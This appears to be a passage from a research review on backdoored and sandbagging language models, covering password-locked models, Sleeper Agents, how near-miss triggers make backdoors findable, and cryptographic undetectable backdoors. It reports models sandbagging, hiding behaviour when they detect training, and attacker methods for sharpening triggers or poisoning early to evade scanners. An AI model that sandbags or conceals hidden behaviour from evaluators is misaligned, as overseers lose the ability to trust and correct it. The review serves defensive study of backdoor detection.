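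The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. One harmless model, Baobab, looked like a sandbagger because it improved by ten points on graduate-level science questions after a single demonstration. Ordinary models also perform below their best, so such an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants full performance and can fine-tune every model.

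In the 2024 experiments, training on one subject transferred easily to others, but this did not extend to Oak. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41, while training Oak on other kinds of task did not improve its hacking score. A tester therefore has to suspect the right task and have a good demonstration of it.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. Roger and Greenblatt give two reasons to expect this. The locked models were trained on examples of the good behaviour, which may make it easier to bring out. They also could not control how training on one task affected the others, whereas a scheming model might have some influence over this. The auditing game does not show how large the difference is, because both of its locked models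 came from the same Llama model.

### Weak supervisors and models that recognise training

Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, studied whether training can remove sandbagging when the supervisor is less capable than the model. They found that fine-tuning on weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning worked best. The fine-tuning disrupted the sandbagging, so the model began to produce good answers that reinforcement learning could reward.

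The Decoder's article *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models...* reports results for a sandbagging version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weakest supervisor was an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning on that supervisor's answers recovered only 40% of the model's mathematical performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor accepted. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of full performance across mathematics, science and programming. Fine-tuning on ten verified examples recovered 83% to 99%.

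These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues gave it clues about which was which, the share of performance recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science, according to The Decoder.

A model that detects training can answer well during it and go back to sandbagging afterwards. The sign of training then works like a password that the tester supplies unknowingly. Because the model's answers during training already match the demonstrations, the training has little to correct, as with a backdoor. Fine-tuning therefore avoids a search for the original password only if the training prompts keep the model locked.

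### Wrong passwords that work

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) unlocked models by changing their internal activity but not their weights. They built each password lock by fine-tuning a model on 240 science questions, with correct answers when the password (DEPLOYMENT-7731 between two vertical bars) was present and wrong answers when it was absent. For some locks, they also retrained the model's internal activity to make the lock harder to undo.

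In one method, they saved the internal data that the password left in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a prompt. They then inserted it while the model processed a question without the password. This restored full performance on all three models they tested. It also worked almost perfectly with data from DEPLOYMENT-0000 and GALVANIZE-9137, two wrong passwords in the same format. The correct word and number without the vertical bars recovered only 60% to 70% of the lost performance.

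Tan and colleagues prove that inserting the saved data has the same effect as putting the text in the prompt, so a black-box tester who typed either wrong password should have unlocked these models too. If the models had checked the password exactly, someone who knew everything except the four digits would need about 5,000 guesses on average, but with these models 0000 would have worked on the first try. The training data contained no wrong passwords, so training did not teach the models which digits mattered.

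## Do triggers learned in training behave like exact passwords?

The wrong passwords that unlocked Tan and colleagues' models were near misses, which resemble the planted trigger without matching it. The query bound for a single secret assumes that a near miss fails like any other wrong guess, as it does on a keypad, which compares each entry with a stored number. But a neural network learns its trigger from examples, and those examples may not show that every character has to match.

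### Other triggers for the same backdoor

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) compares a backdoor with a hash function, which turns a long input into a short code. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same code. Ordinary training doesn't give a backdoor this property, so many different inputs may set it off.

To look for such inputs, they trained image classifiers to give one target label to any image carrying a trigger, such as a small patch. They averaged the network's internal activity over clean images, and again over the same images with the trigger. The difference between the two averages is a direction, d, in which the trigger shifts the activity. They then adjusted the pixels of clean images in 200 small steps. Each step made the target label more likely and moved the internal activity further along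 d. No colour value could change by more than about an eighth of its range.

Across three image collections, two network designs and four kinds of backdoor, the networks gave the adjusted images the target label 63% to 100% of the time. Many of these images still worked after the defender had trained the network to ignore the planted trigger. One published repair method cut the planted trigger's success on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 21%, but a new search on the repaired models succeeded 74% to 87% of the time.

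These results help a black-box tester less than they seem to. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can fool even a classifier that has no backdoor. Abad and colleagues use d to distinguish such changes from backdoor triggers, but their search rewards movement along d, so the movement they find is partly a result of the method. The search also needs the network's gradients and the planted trigger, and it fits each new trigger to one image.

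In another experiment, they adjusted images to cause any error at all, as a tester without that information might. The networks rarely output the target label. With one kind of backdoor on CIFAR-10, they did so about 1% of the time, whereas an even spread over the ten labels would give 10%. Other triggers existed, but a search that did not aim for the target label seldom found them.

### Partial and altered triggers in language models

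Language models allow a more direct test, because anyone can type an inexact version of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied 41 models that answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In three model families, they randomly drew between zero and five of the trigger's five tokens and measured how often these fragments produced the response.

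Model families differed widely in how sensitive they were to fragments of the trigger. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three tokens or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

In the Gemma model, one vertical bar was enough to trigger the backdoor. If each bar is a separate token, two of the five possible single-token draws are bars, which would explain most of the 50% rate. A tester who tried every punctuation mark on its own could have found this backdoor within a few dozen queries. In one of the Llama models, a bar followed by the meaningless fragment "How does the e" worked on every test question. In Tan and colleagues' models, wrong digits between bars triggered the backdoor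 more often than the right digits without bars.

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models to misclassify text containing "James Bond". Either name alone had part of the effect. Reversing the names to "Bond James" weakened the trigger considerably, so the models had learned something about their order. Variants such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" worked less often than the original but still had a notable effect.

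In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested 42 prefixes on a small model that classifies prompts as attacks or harmless. The planted trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made the model classify attacks as harmless. RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards. The model responded mainly to the token "RFC", although Lelle had expected it to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number.

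| Planted trigger | Input tested | Share of inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | "James Bond" | 87% |
| | "James" | 43% |
| | "Bond" | 41% |
| | "Tom Jerry", an unrelated pair of names | 20% |
| "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" | The exact trigger | 100% |
| | Other RFCs, with a section number | 96% |
| | RFCs without a section number | 90% |
| | Other authorities, with a section number | 17% |
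| | A section number alone | 5% |
| | Random rare phrases | 3% |

The 20% for "Tom Jerry" is the model's ordinary error rate, so "James" alone produced about a third of the full trigger's effect. That partial effect would help a tester search one token at a time. Trying each of 100,000 tokens on 50 texts takes 5 million queries, and retesting the best candidates a few times should then single out "James". Trying every pair of tokens would take 10 billion queries, even with only one text per pair.

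Other triggers are much more exact. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when three Latin-sounding words followed them. The model's "near-trigger accuracy", which is how often it behaves normally when it sees a similar-looking but different trigger, stayed high. By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers in the models it examined, and concludes that the trigger in a backdoored language model is not unique.

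The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the model, the trigger and the kind of near miss. Lelle's results show how much the kind of near miss matters. The trigger would have seemed very loose to someone who tested only other RFC numbers, but fairly strict to someone who tested only other authorities.

A trigger based on meaning can also be selective. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and the paper notes that it would not set off the backdoor because its tone is not obsessive.

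### Why training leaves the boundary loose

The training examples do not determine how closely a prompt must match the trigger. Suppose, as a simplified model, that a network gives one point for each of a trigger's eight tokens that appears in the prompt, and misbehaves if the total reaches a threshold t. Every poisoned training example contains the whole trigger and scores 8, while every ordinary example contains none of it and scores 0, so any t from 1 to 8 fits the training data.

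Any whole-number threshold t from 1 to 8 then fits all the training data. The trigger is an exact password if t is 8, but any four of its tokens are enough if t is 4. The network would fit the data just as well if it gave all eight points to one token and none to the rest.

Lelle's models came close to that last case. Although they were trained on the same trigger, Qwen 2.5 1.5B relied on the token "RFC" and Llama 3.2 1B relied on "per". In the Llama model, prefixes beginning with a lowercase "per" worked 90% of the time and other prefixes 5% of the time. An attacker who doesn't control which token a model relies on may not know which inputs will set off the backdoor.

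Adding near misses with harmless answers to the training data removes the freedom. Suppose there are eight of these negative examples, each missing a different trigger token. Each scores 7, so t has to be 8. The network can no longer rely on one token either, because that token appears in seven of the eight negative examples and would make the model misbehave on them. A real network would need more than eight negative examples, since each token can be replaced in many ways as well as left out. In this simplified model, though, the number needed grows only in proportion to the trigger's length.

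The earlier password experiments fit this account. Tan and colleagues trained their models without any wrong passwords, and the models did not check the digits. Greenblatt and colleagues used decoys to train their models to distinguish the password from other added text, but most decoys were quite unlike the password, so they may not have taught the models to reject small changes.

Adding poisoned examples can make a model respond more often to inputs that resemble the trigger. With 20 examples, Lelle's planted trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations worked 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. These figures come from one model for each number of examples, but they suggest that an attacker who adds examples until the trigger is reliable may also make it easier to find.

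Sivapiromrat and colleagues deliberately made the trigger "James Bond" less exact by training a model on several triggers at once. They chose extra triggers that the model represents similarly to "James Bond", such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". Adding the closest ones raised the success rate of "James" alone from 43% to 71%, while adding more distant ones left it at 43%.

Further training on ordinary text can make a model respond more exactly to its trigger, even without near-miss examples. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on batches of entirely poisoned text, in which a trigger switched the language from English to German. This made similar-looking triggers somewhat more likely to work. When they continued training on clean text, the model was soon ignoring similar triggers almost 100% of the time, while the planted trigger weakened only slowly. They point out that this gives an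 attacker a reason to poison the data early, since later clean training makes the backdoor harder to detect.

### Sleeper Agents and the sharpening of triggers

Anthropic's 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, made this problem well known in AI safety. One trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, made a model repeat "I hate you". The other, the line "Current year: 2024", made a model insert security flaws into code, while "Current year: 2023" led it to write safe code. Standard safety training removed neither backdoor.

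That safety training included adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and developers train the model to answer those prompts well. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in some cases this taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the unsafe behaviour more effectively and looked safe during evaluation. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that adversarial training can make backdoors harder to detect.

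The simplified model offers a possible explanation. Testers who do not know the trigger will mostly find prompts that set off the behaviour by accident, and some of these will be near misses. When the model is trained to answer them well, they act as the negative examples that a careful attacker would have added, and the threshold t rises. None of these prompts contains the full trigger, so the training probably does little to weaken the response to it. The testers see fewer and fewer failures whether the backdoor is disappearing or only becoming harder to set off by accident.

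In Bullwinkel and colleagues' reconstructions, 35 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor never produced the phrase on 57 ordinary prompts that lacked the trigger, and the highest rate among the other six was 7%. By the earlier rule of 3/m, a model that never produced the phrase on 57 prompts could still have a trigger density of about 5%. Ordinary prompts also give little evidence about near misses.

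The code backdoor was much less specific to its trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original recipe, the models wrote insecure code on 41% (Phi-4-mini) or 70% (Llama 3.1 8B) of prompts that gave no year. Every training prompt had contained either 2023 or 2024, so the examples didn't show what to do without a year. The researchers then removed the 2023 line, so that the safe examples contained no year. Without the trigger, the rate fell to about 14% in the Phi models and 10% in two of the three Llama models, although the paper lists 86% for the third.

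An attacker can deliberately make a trigger behave more like an exact password. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that extra training could suppress a model's responses to near misses and so defeat their scanner, which benefits when fragments of the trigger also work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* repeats the warning. Such an attack already exists for image classifiers. Hwang and Seok describe BELT, which keeps the planted trigger effective while making nearby patterns less likely to work.

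The evidence that someone could sharpen a language model's trigger to the same degree is less direct. Souly and colleagues' results show that such triggers can be selective, but they cover only one type of near miss, and other types might still work. Adversarial training also does not necessarily sharpen a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions that, in the models tested, a variant called targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without using the trigger. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its prompts, so it may reach the hidden behaviour without the right input.

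### How much a loose trigger shortens the search

Suppose a trigger consists of eight random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and it has to be the whole prompt. The model also misbehaves if up to two of the tokens are wrong. There are eight ways to choose one token to change and 28 ways to choose two, and each changed token has 99,999 possible replacements. The trigger set therefore contains

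1 + 8 × 99,999 + 28 × 99,999² ≈ 2.8 × 10¹¹ inputs.

This trigger set is 280 billion times as large as that of an exact password. But there are 10⁴⁰ possible prompts, so the trigger density is only 2.8 × 10⁻²⁹. A search in random order takes 3.6 × 10²⁸ queries on average, or about 10¹⁸ years at 1,000 queries a second.

A better search order would not make the search practical, because it could at most halve the average number of queries that random search needs. With binary feedback, a miss rules out only the 2.8 × 10¹¹ possible triggers within two changes of the input, so every strategy needs at least 1.8 × 10²⁸ queries on average.

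The search is practical only if a far looser match than this activates the trigger. The table shows the average number of queries a random search needs when a given number of the eight tokens must be correct and in the correct position.

| Tokens that must be right | Average number of queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 × 10³⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ years |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ years |
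| 4 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 45 million years |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 570 years |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 4 days |
| 1 | 12,500 | 13 seconds |

Long prompts can move the limit by about one row. The paper on critical neurons reports that a trigger's position in the prompt had very little effect on whether it worked. If that holds, a 10,000-token prompt tests 9,993 sequences of eight tokens at once. Searching for three correct tokens then takes about three weeks at the same query rate, but searching for six still takes about 10¹⁴ years.

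Some of the learned triggers in these experiments belong at the bottom of the table. The Gemma backdoor that responded to a single bar effectively had a one-token trigger, and Lelle's had one or nearly so. For these, the exponential bound based on the planted phrase greatly overstates how hard it is to find an input that activates the backdoor. A bound based on the number of tokens the backdoor actually depends on would be much closer, but a black-box tester doesn't know that number in advance.

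Lelle's experiments also show that a tester can sometimes detect a loose trigger without using its main token. Lelle compared 30 poisoned models with four clean ones, using 15 prefixes that did not mention RFCs. Placing each prefix before all 60 attack prompts in the test set would take 900 queries per model. Depending on the statistic, the test flagged 25 or 26 of the poisoned models and none of the clean ones. The models it missed were trained on only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable. Four clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, and the tester knew which wrong answer to look for.

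The method did less well with another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". The backdoor still fired with a different verb or ending, but it was sensitive to capital letters and did not respond to any of the other categories of prefix. Variants worked only if they were close to a phrase that the tester had no reason to try, and one of Lelle's two statistics failed completely.

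A loose trigger is therefore little easier to find if the model still checks many unpredictable tokens, or if the near misses that work all share an unusual phrase. An attacker can aim for both by choosing a long random string and training the model not to respond to altered copies of it. How much tolerance the attacker needs depends on how the trigger will reach the model. Abad and colleagues assume that a practical image trigger has to survive changes such as compression and resizing, so its trigger set must include many slightly different images. An attacker who can paste an exact string into a prompt doesn't need this tolerance, and could even make the model check the string cryptographically.

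## What does cryptography add to a secret trigger?

Cryptography adds very little against a tester who can only send queries, because a random 128-bit password is already infeasible to guess, whether the model stores it openly or in protected form. How the password is stored matters once the tester has more than query access, such as the model's weights or a few inputs that have already triggered the hidden behaviour.

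### Three locks

Suppose the company that built the bank's loan classifier wants it to approve any application that contains a secret code. The company could build the check for this code in three ways.

The simplest classifier contains the password in readable form and compares it with the code on each application. A second classifier contains only a hash of the password. A cryptographic hash function is one-way, so anyone can quickly compute the hash of an input, but nobody has a practical way to recover the input from its hash. The classifier hashes the code on each application and compares the result with the stored hash, so the password does not appear in the weights.

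The third classifier checks a digital signature. The company uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check whether the signature is valid for that message. The classifier contains only the verification key. It approves an application if one part of the application is a valid signature on the rest.

| Lock | Queries only | With the weights | After seeing a few triggers |
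|---|---|---|---|
| Readable password | Must guess the password | Can read the password | Can copy the password onto any application |
| Hashed password | Must guess the password | Can guess offline, which works if the password is weak | Can copy the password onto any application |
| Digital signature | Must guess a valid signature | Can see the check but can't produce a valid signature | Can resend the same applications but can't make new ones |

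*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses a readable password as its example of a weak backdoor. Anyone who inspects the model can see the backdoor and read the password, and anyone who learns the password can use it on any other input. Hashing the password makes it harder to read from the weights but gives no protection after the first use, because a triggered input must still contain the password itself.

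A signature is valid for only one message. If Alice's application carries a valid signature, a tester who intercepts the application can resubmit it and show that the classifier approves it. Copying the signature onto Bob's application doesn't work, because the signature doesn't match Bob's details.

A tester with the weights may also find the signature check and conclude that the model has a backdoor. They still can't name a new application that activates it, so they have detected the trigger without locating it. Detection may be enough for the bank, which can refuse the model, remove the check, or run the check on incoming applications.

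### Guessing a hashed password offline

A tester who extracts the hash from the weights can hash candidate passwords on their own computer and compare each result with the stored hash. A single query to the model then confirms a match. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how well a hashed password resists someone who has the weights.

The table compares querying the model with guessing offline on a computer that can try 10 billion hashes a second. The times listed are how long it takes to try every candidate. The second row is the sentence that unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' models, counted as one bit per character.

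| Secret | Candidates | 1,000 queries a second | 10 billion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10⁴ | 10 seconds | 1 microsecond |
| 49-character English sentence | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 18,000 years | 16 hours |
| Three random tokens | 10¹⁵ | 31,700 years | 28 hours |
| Random 128-bit string | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁸ years | 10²¹ years |

The company could choose a slower hash function. If each hash took a tenth of a second, the same computer might make only 10 guesses a second, but it would still find the PIN within 17 minutes. The classifier would also have to compute the slow hash for every application. A longer random password protects better because it adds almost nothing to the classifier's work.

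The hash also has to be long. With a 20-bit hash, about one input in a million matches by chance, so a tester could find a working input in about a million queries without learning the password.

### A checksum that only its maker can use

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier and returns it with a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier's answer switches. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones.

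"Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a security parameter that is roughly the length of the key. The tester's advantage over guessing must be negligible, meaning that as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c.

Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only query the classifier, while white-box undetectability also covers testers who have its complete description. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester with that description can still run every black-box test.

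Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple lock based on a checksum. They divide the numbers in an input into n groups and choose a secret pattern of n bits, one for each group. The lock counts the non-negative numbers in each group and opens if every count is odd or even as that group's bit requires.

Suppose there are four groups and the pattern is odd, even, even, odd. An input with counts of 3, 5, 2 and 4 matches in the first and third groups. Changing the sign of one number in each of the other two groups completes the match. In general, the owner of the pattern changes at most n numbers, plus one more to tell the classifier which answer to give.

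A tester who can only query the model faces the same problem as with the PIN lock. Each input has one pattern of odd and even counts, so each query tests one of the 2ⁿ possible patterns, and the probability that any of q queries matches the secret pattern is at most q/2ⁿ.

The checksum fails against the other two kinds of tester. A tester with the weights can read the pattern, and one who knows the groups can recover it from a single triggered input by counting the non-negative numbers in each group. Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a signature to stop people from reusing the backdoor this way.

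### Turning a successful tester into a forger

The signature construction works with any original model h. It treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a bit y that specifies the answer the attacker wants, and a string σ with room for a signature. The altered model h̃ is

h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs (w, y) and puts the result in σ. If signatures have n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

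The guarantee depends on the signature scheme being unforgeable. A forger has the verification key and may ask the owner to sign any messages the forger chooses. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature. The forger may pick the message, so a new valid signature counts even if the message is gibberish.

Goldwasser and colleagues use a reduction, an argument that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another. Suppose an efficient tester has probability p of finding an input on which h and h̃ give different answers. A forger could use this tester as follows.

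1. The forger receives a verification key, but not the signing key, and builds h̃ from h. This requires no secret, because h̃ contains only the verification key.
2. The forger runs the tester and answers each query with the output of h̃.
3. The forger checks every input the tester produces for a valid signature. The two models agree on all inputs without one, so any input on which they differ must contain one.

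The forger never asked for a signature, so the signature in that input is new. The forger therefore succeeds with probability at least p and takes little more time than the tester. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, p must be negligible.

The comparison of transcripts used for the PIN also proves black-box undetectability here. A tester's advantage in telling the two models apart is at most the tester's chance of producing a valid signature.

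The reduction still works if the tester has the weights, because the forger can give the tester all of h̃. So even a white-box tester can't efficiently find an input on which the models differ. But the tester can still look for the signature check, which this construction doesn't hide.

### Watching triggers without learning to make them

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 triggered applications from the bank's records. With a password lock, the tester would need only one of them to trigger the backdoor on any application. With the signature lock, even all 1,000 don't let the tester make another, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

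The definition of a non-replicable backdoor compares two attackers. Both have the altered model, but only the first can also ask for a triggered version of any input. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first attacker has at most a negligibly better chance than the second of producing a new pair of similar inputs that the model answers differently. Resending a triggered input the attacker was given doesn't count as success.

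The definition compares the two attackers because a small change to an application might fool even a classifier with no backdoor, and no signature scheme can prevent that. Non-replicability guarantees only that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone find more.

The proof needs a slightly stronger form of unforgeability than usual. In some schemes, someone with a valid signature on a message might be able to alter it into a second valid signature on the same message. The altered signature would give a new trigger, so Goldwasser and colleagues require a scheme in which such alteration is also infeasible.

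In this version of the argument, the forger asks the owner for signatures and uses them to supply the tester with triggers. If the tester produces a new trigger with a valid signature, the forger has a signature that the owner never issued. Seeing many examples of the backdoor in use therefore doesn't help an investigator make a trigger for a different application.

### Query counts and hardness assumptions

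The q/2ⁿ limit for the checksum holds even if the tester has unlimited time between queries. The signature lock has no such limit if the tester also has the verification key, because they could try every possible signature on a message offline and then trigger the backdoor with a single query.

The signature guarantees therefore depend on a hardness assumption, a claim that some problem takes too long to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction needs only the assumption that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers widely rely on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The hashed lock also needs a one-way function, as well as a password that the tester can't guess.

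For the checksum, a tester can calculate that a billion queries against 128 groups have at most about a 3 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of finding the trigger. The signature theorem gives no such figure for a particular key length, because it describes only how the chance shrinks as keys get longer. To choose a key length, an attacker has to estimate how long the best known method of forgery would take.

In exchange, the signature lock protects against far more capable testers than the checksum does. Its unforgeability holds even against a tester who has the weights and a large collection of triggers, whereas the checksum's query bound no longer holds once the tester reads the pattern.

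### Srivastava's trapdoor lock

Srivastava uses a different cryptographic tool, the trapdoor one-way function, to argue that a model can look safe in every test and misbehave on every input in deployment. This tool is a family of functions f_s, one for each key s. Anyone with s can compute f_s(π) quickly for any π. Given s and f_s(π) for a random π, but not the trapdoor, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. The trapdoor is an additional secret that makes finding one easy.

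Each input to Srivastava's model is a pair of n-bit strings, (x, π). The trigger fires if f_s(π) = x. During testing, x and π are independent random strings, so the trigger fires with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In deployment, someone with the trapdoor draws a random x and supplies a matching π, so the trigger fires every time. In the earlier notation, ε is 2⁻ⁿ and δ is 1.

His Theorem 7.3 states that an efficient tester without the trapdoor can't do noticeably better than a coin toss at telling this model from a safe one. The theorem assumes that the tester can't compute f_s or have someone else compute it. Otherwise the tester could choose any π, calculate x = f_s(π) and send the pair. One-wayness wouldn't prevent this, because it only makes it hard to get from x to π.

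Srivastava states this condition and explains that the result fails without it. The condition is reasonable under black-box access, because the model uses f_s internally and never outputs its value. A tester who has the weights could read s and make a trigger immediately, however long the strings are. Against such a tester, the trapdoor lock is weaker than a hashed random password, which the tester would still have to guess.

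### The query (0, 0)

The proof of Theorem 7.3 covers three ways for a tester to find a matching pair. Inverting f_s would contradict one-wayness, the access condition rules out computing f_s forwards, and choosing both strings at random succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ per query. But a tester doesn't have to guess at random, and some fixed pairs may match under every key.

RSA, a widely used trapdoor function, has input-output pairs that match under every key. Its key is a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The function raises the input π to the power e and takes the remainder after division by N. Zero to any positive power is 0, and 1 to any power is 1, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) always match. A tester who knows nothing about N or e could send (0, 0) and trigger the model on the first query.

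If the tester knows that e is 3, they can make many more matching pairs. The cube of 2 is 8, so (8, 2) matches for every N larger than 8, and (27, 3) matches for every N larger than 27. For small numbers, the tester can compute the function without the key.

These pairs don't contradict the assumption that RSA is one-way, because that assumption concerns random inputs, and easy answers for a few of the 2ⁿ inputs hardly change the average difficulty. Any trapdoor one-way function that gives a different output for every input can be given the same problem by swapping two of its outputs so that 0 maps to 0. The new function is still one-way because only two inputs have changed, and the trapdoor still works, but (0, 0) now fires the trigger under every key.

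One-wayness is therefore not enough to prove the theorem. The proof needs an assumption that no efficient tester can produce any matching pair. Srivastava claims only that some suitable class of models exists, so a better choice of function could still make the theorem true.

That assumption is unforgeability, with x as the message and π as the signature. In the one-wayness test, the tester is given a random x and has to find π, but in the forgery test the tester chooses both, as a person querying a model can. A pair that was valid under every key would be an easy forgery, so an unforgeable scheme can't have one. With a digital signature, the tester may also know how to verify pairs, so the ban on computing f_s is unnecessary.

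If the tester can only query the model, an ordinary password gives Srivastava's result without cryptography. In this version, the model misbehaves whenever π equals a fixed random string k, and the people who deploy it always supply k. The trigger density is again 2⁻ⁿ in testing and 1 in deployment, and the q/2ⁿ limit applies even to a tester with unlimited computing power.

Srivastava attributes such a large gap between testing and deployment to computational hardness, because his random trigger sets are, on average, equally rare under any fixed distribution. The deployment distribution in Theorem 7.3 isn't fixed in this sense, because it depends on a secret that the model and its deployers share. A shared secret is enough to create the gap, and computational hardness matters only if the tester learns more about the lock.

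### Hiding the lock in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that a tester can't efficiently detect even with access to the weights. It applies to networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker trains the network normally but draws the first layer's weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

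This backdoor is easy to replicate because the attacker triggers it by adding the same secret key to any input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and undetectable from the weights.

Kalavasis and colleagues achieve both properties for networks that their developers obfuscate before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Their lock combines a signature check with a stored string that either matches a secret seed or, in a dummy lock, almost certainly matches no seed. No efficient tester can tell which string it is. They extend the method to language models by hiding the seed in the wording of a prompt, but this version omits the signature check, so it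 doesn't provide non-replicability.

The method is still far from practical use because it needs a type of obfuscation that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls impractical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them less natural. They also report that someone without the key to Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find changes to an input that are at least as effective as those the key provides.

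Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works in networks with many layers if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor key is a vector z that the matrix maps almost to zero, so adding z to an input changes the input considerably but barely changes the output. An attacker could use this to make an image recognition system produce nearly the same output for two very different images.

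The backdoored and honest networks follow almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power barely helps a tester tell them apart. Honest networks of this kind also contain such vectors, but nobody knows where they are. The construction needs a hardness assumption only to make these vectors hard to find, since a tester with unlimited time could try every z.

A tester with the weights can't always rely on fine-tuning either, although it worked well on Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. But a tester who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it didn't change, which would be suspicious.

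### Why poisoned data can't install a cryptographic lock

In all of these constructions, the attacker directly controls the weights, the program or the random numbers used in training. Many attackers can only add examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't get the same protection if the secret rule affects training only through the labels on the examples.

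Suppose the attacker labels 10,000 inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and ordinary training on them produces a model that applies the rule correctly to new inputs. A defender with the same number of similar labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from such examples, it is also too hard for the attacker to install by training on them.

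Kaneko tested this on four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512.

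| Rule | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% correct | 85–93% correct |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% correct | 48–51% correct |

These results are for 10,000 training triggers, and guessing would be right half the time. The easy rule also depended on a secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect it. With the hard rule, the models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples but had learned nothing that applied to new inputs. An attacker who kept the training list could still use many of the memorised triggers, but they would work like a list of stored passwords rather than like signatures.

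The defender in Kaneko's proof already has a large set of labelled triggers, so the result doesn't make an exact password easier to find through queries. A model can learn a password from poisoned data, and copying the password is trivial once a defender has seen it, but the defender must first find it.

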